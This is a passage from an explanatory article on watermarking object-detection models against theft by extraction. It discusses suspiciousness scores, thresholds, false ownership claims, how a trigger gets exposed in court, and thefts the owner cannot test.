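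Neither study tested marks in boxes, but the suspiciousness score has a similar weakness because it compares the suspect with the accuser's own model. If that model draws compact cars 5% too short on each side, any accurate detector will appear to enlarge them and score about 1.10. A judge can detect this by running several independent detectors on the same images, or by using boxes drawn by neutral people as the reference.

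The judge also has to choose a threshold, and Liu and colleagues describe three options. If innocent detectors score up to 1.03 and known copies score at least 1.07, a threshold of 1.03 catches nearly all copies but could flag another innocent detector as stolen. A threshold of 1.07 protects innocent detectors, but a thief can avoid detection by weakening the mark slightly. The third option, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice, is a value in between, based on the scores of both groups. But their false claims succeeded at that threshold too, against every scheme they tested.

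Marks in class labels allow a much stronger statistical argument than marks in boxes. With 256 classes and 70 marked images, Szyller and colleagues would accept as few as 14 matches as proof, because an independent model has less than a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching that many wrong labels. No such calculation exists for box marks, because box sizes vary continuously and each detector has its own biases. The owner's case therefore depends on how many independent detectors they tested and how varied those were.

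The accused may claim that the owner's model is the copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) suggests that the judge ask both sides for a working model without any watermark. An owner who marks only the model's answers always has such a model, because the victim model never contained the mark, but a thief would first have to remove the mark from the copy.

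A public hearing could also reveal the secret trigger. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes the conflict between giving evidence that a neutral party can reproduce and keeping the secret. Once the accused knows that the trigger is compact cars, they can correct those boxes, and so can every other thief who reads the judgment. The owner then needs a new cluster, and copies stolen earlier will still carry only the old mark.

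### Thefts that leave nothing to test

The owner can test a suspect model only if it answers their queries. They can therefore test a copy that a competitor sells as a public service, but not one used inside a factory or only to prepare adversarial images. A thief might also refuse the test images or return altered boxes for them, so the owner should mix them with other pictures and send them from ordinary-looking accounts.

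The mark also depends on which boxes the thief collected. Someone who copies only the pedestrian class never receives the enlarged car boxes, so their detector won't carry the mark. The owner can reduce this risk by choosing one trigger cluster in each valuable class, which means altering more boxes.

Koda and Morikawa leave open whether the mark survives data-free theft. Noise-like pictures would rarely produce an object that falls into the trigger cluster, so the copy would carry no mark. Pictures from a modern image generator are more likely to contain recognisable compact cars, but it is untested whether the vectors of those cars land within ε of the vectors of real ones. An owner can find out by generating a few thousand street scenes, sending them through the marking step and counting how many boxes it enlarges.
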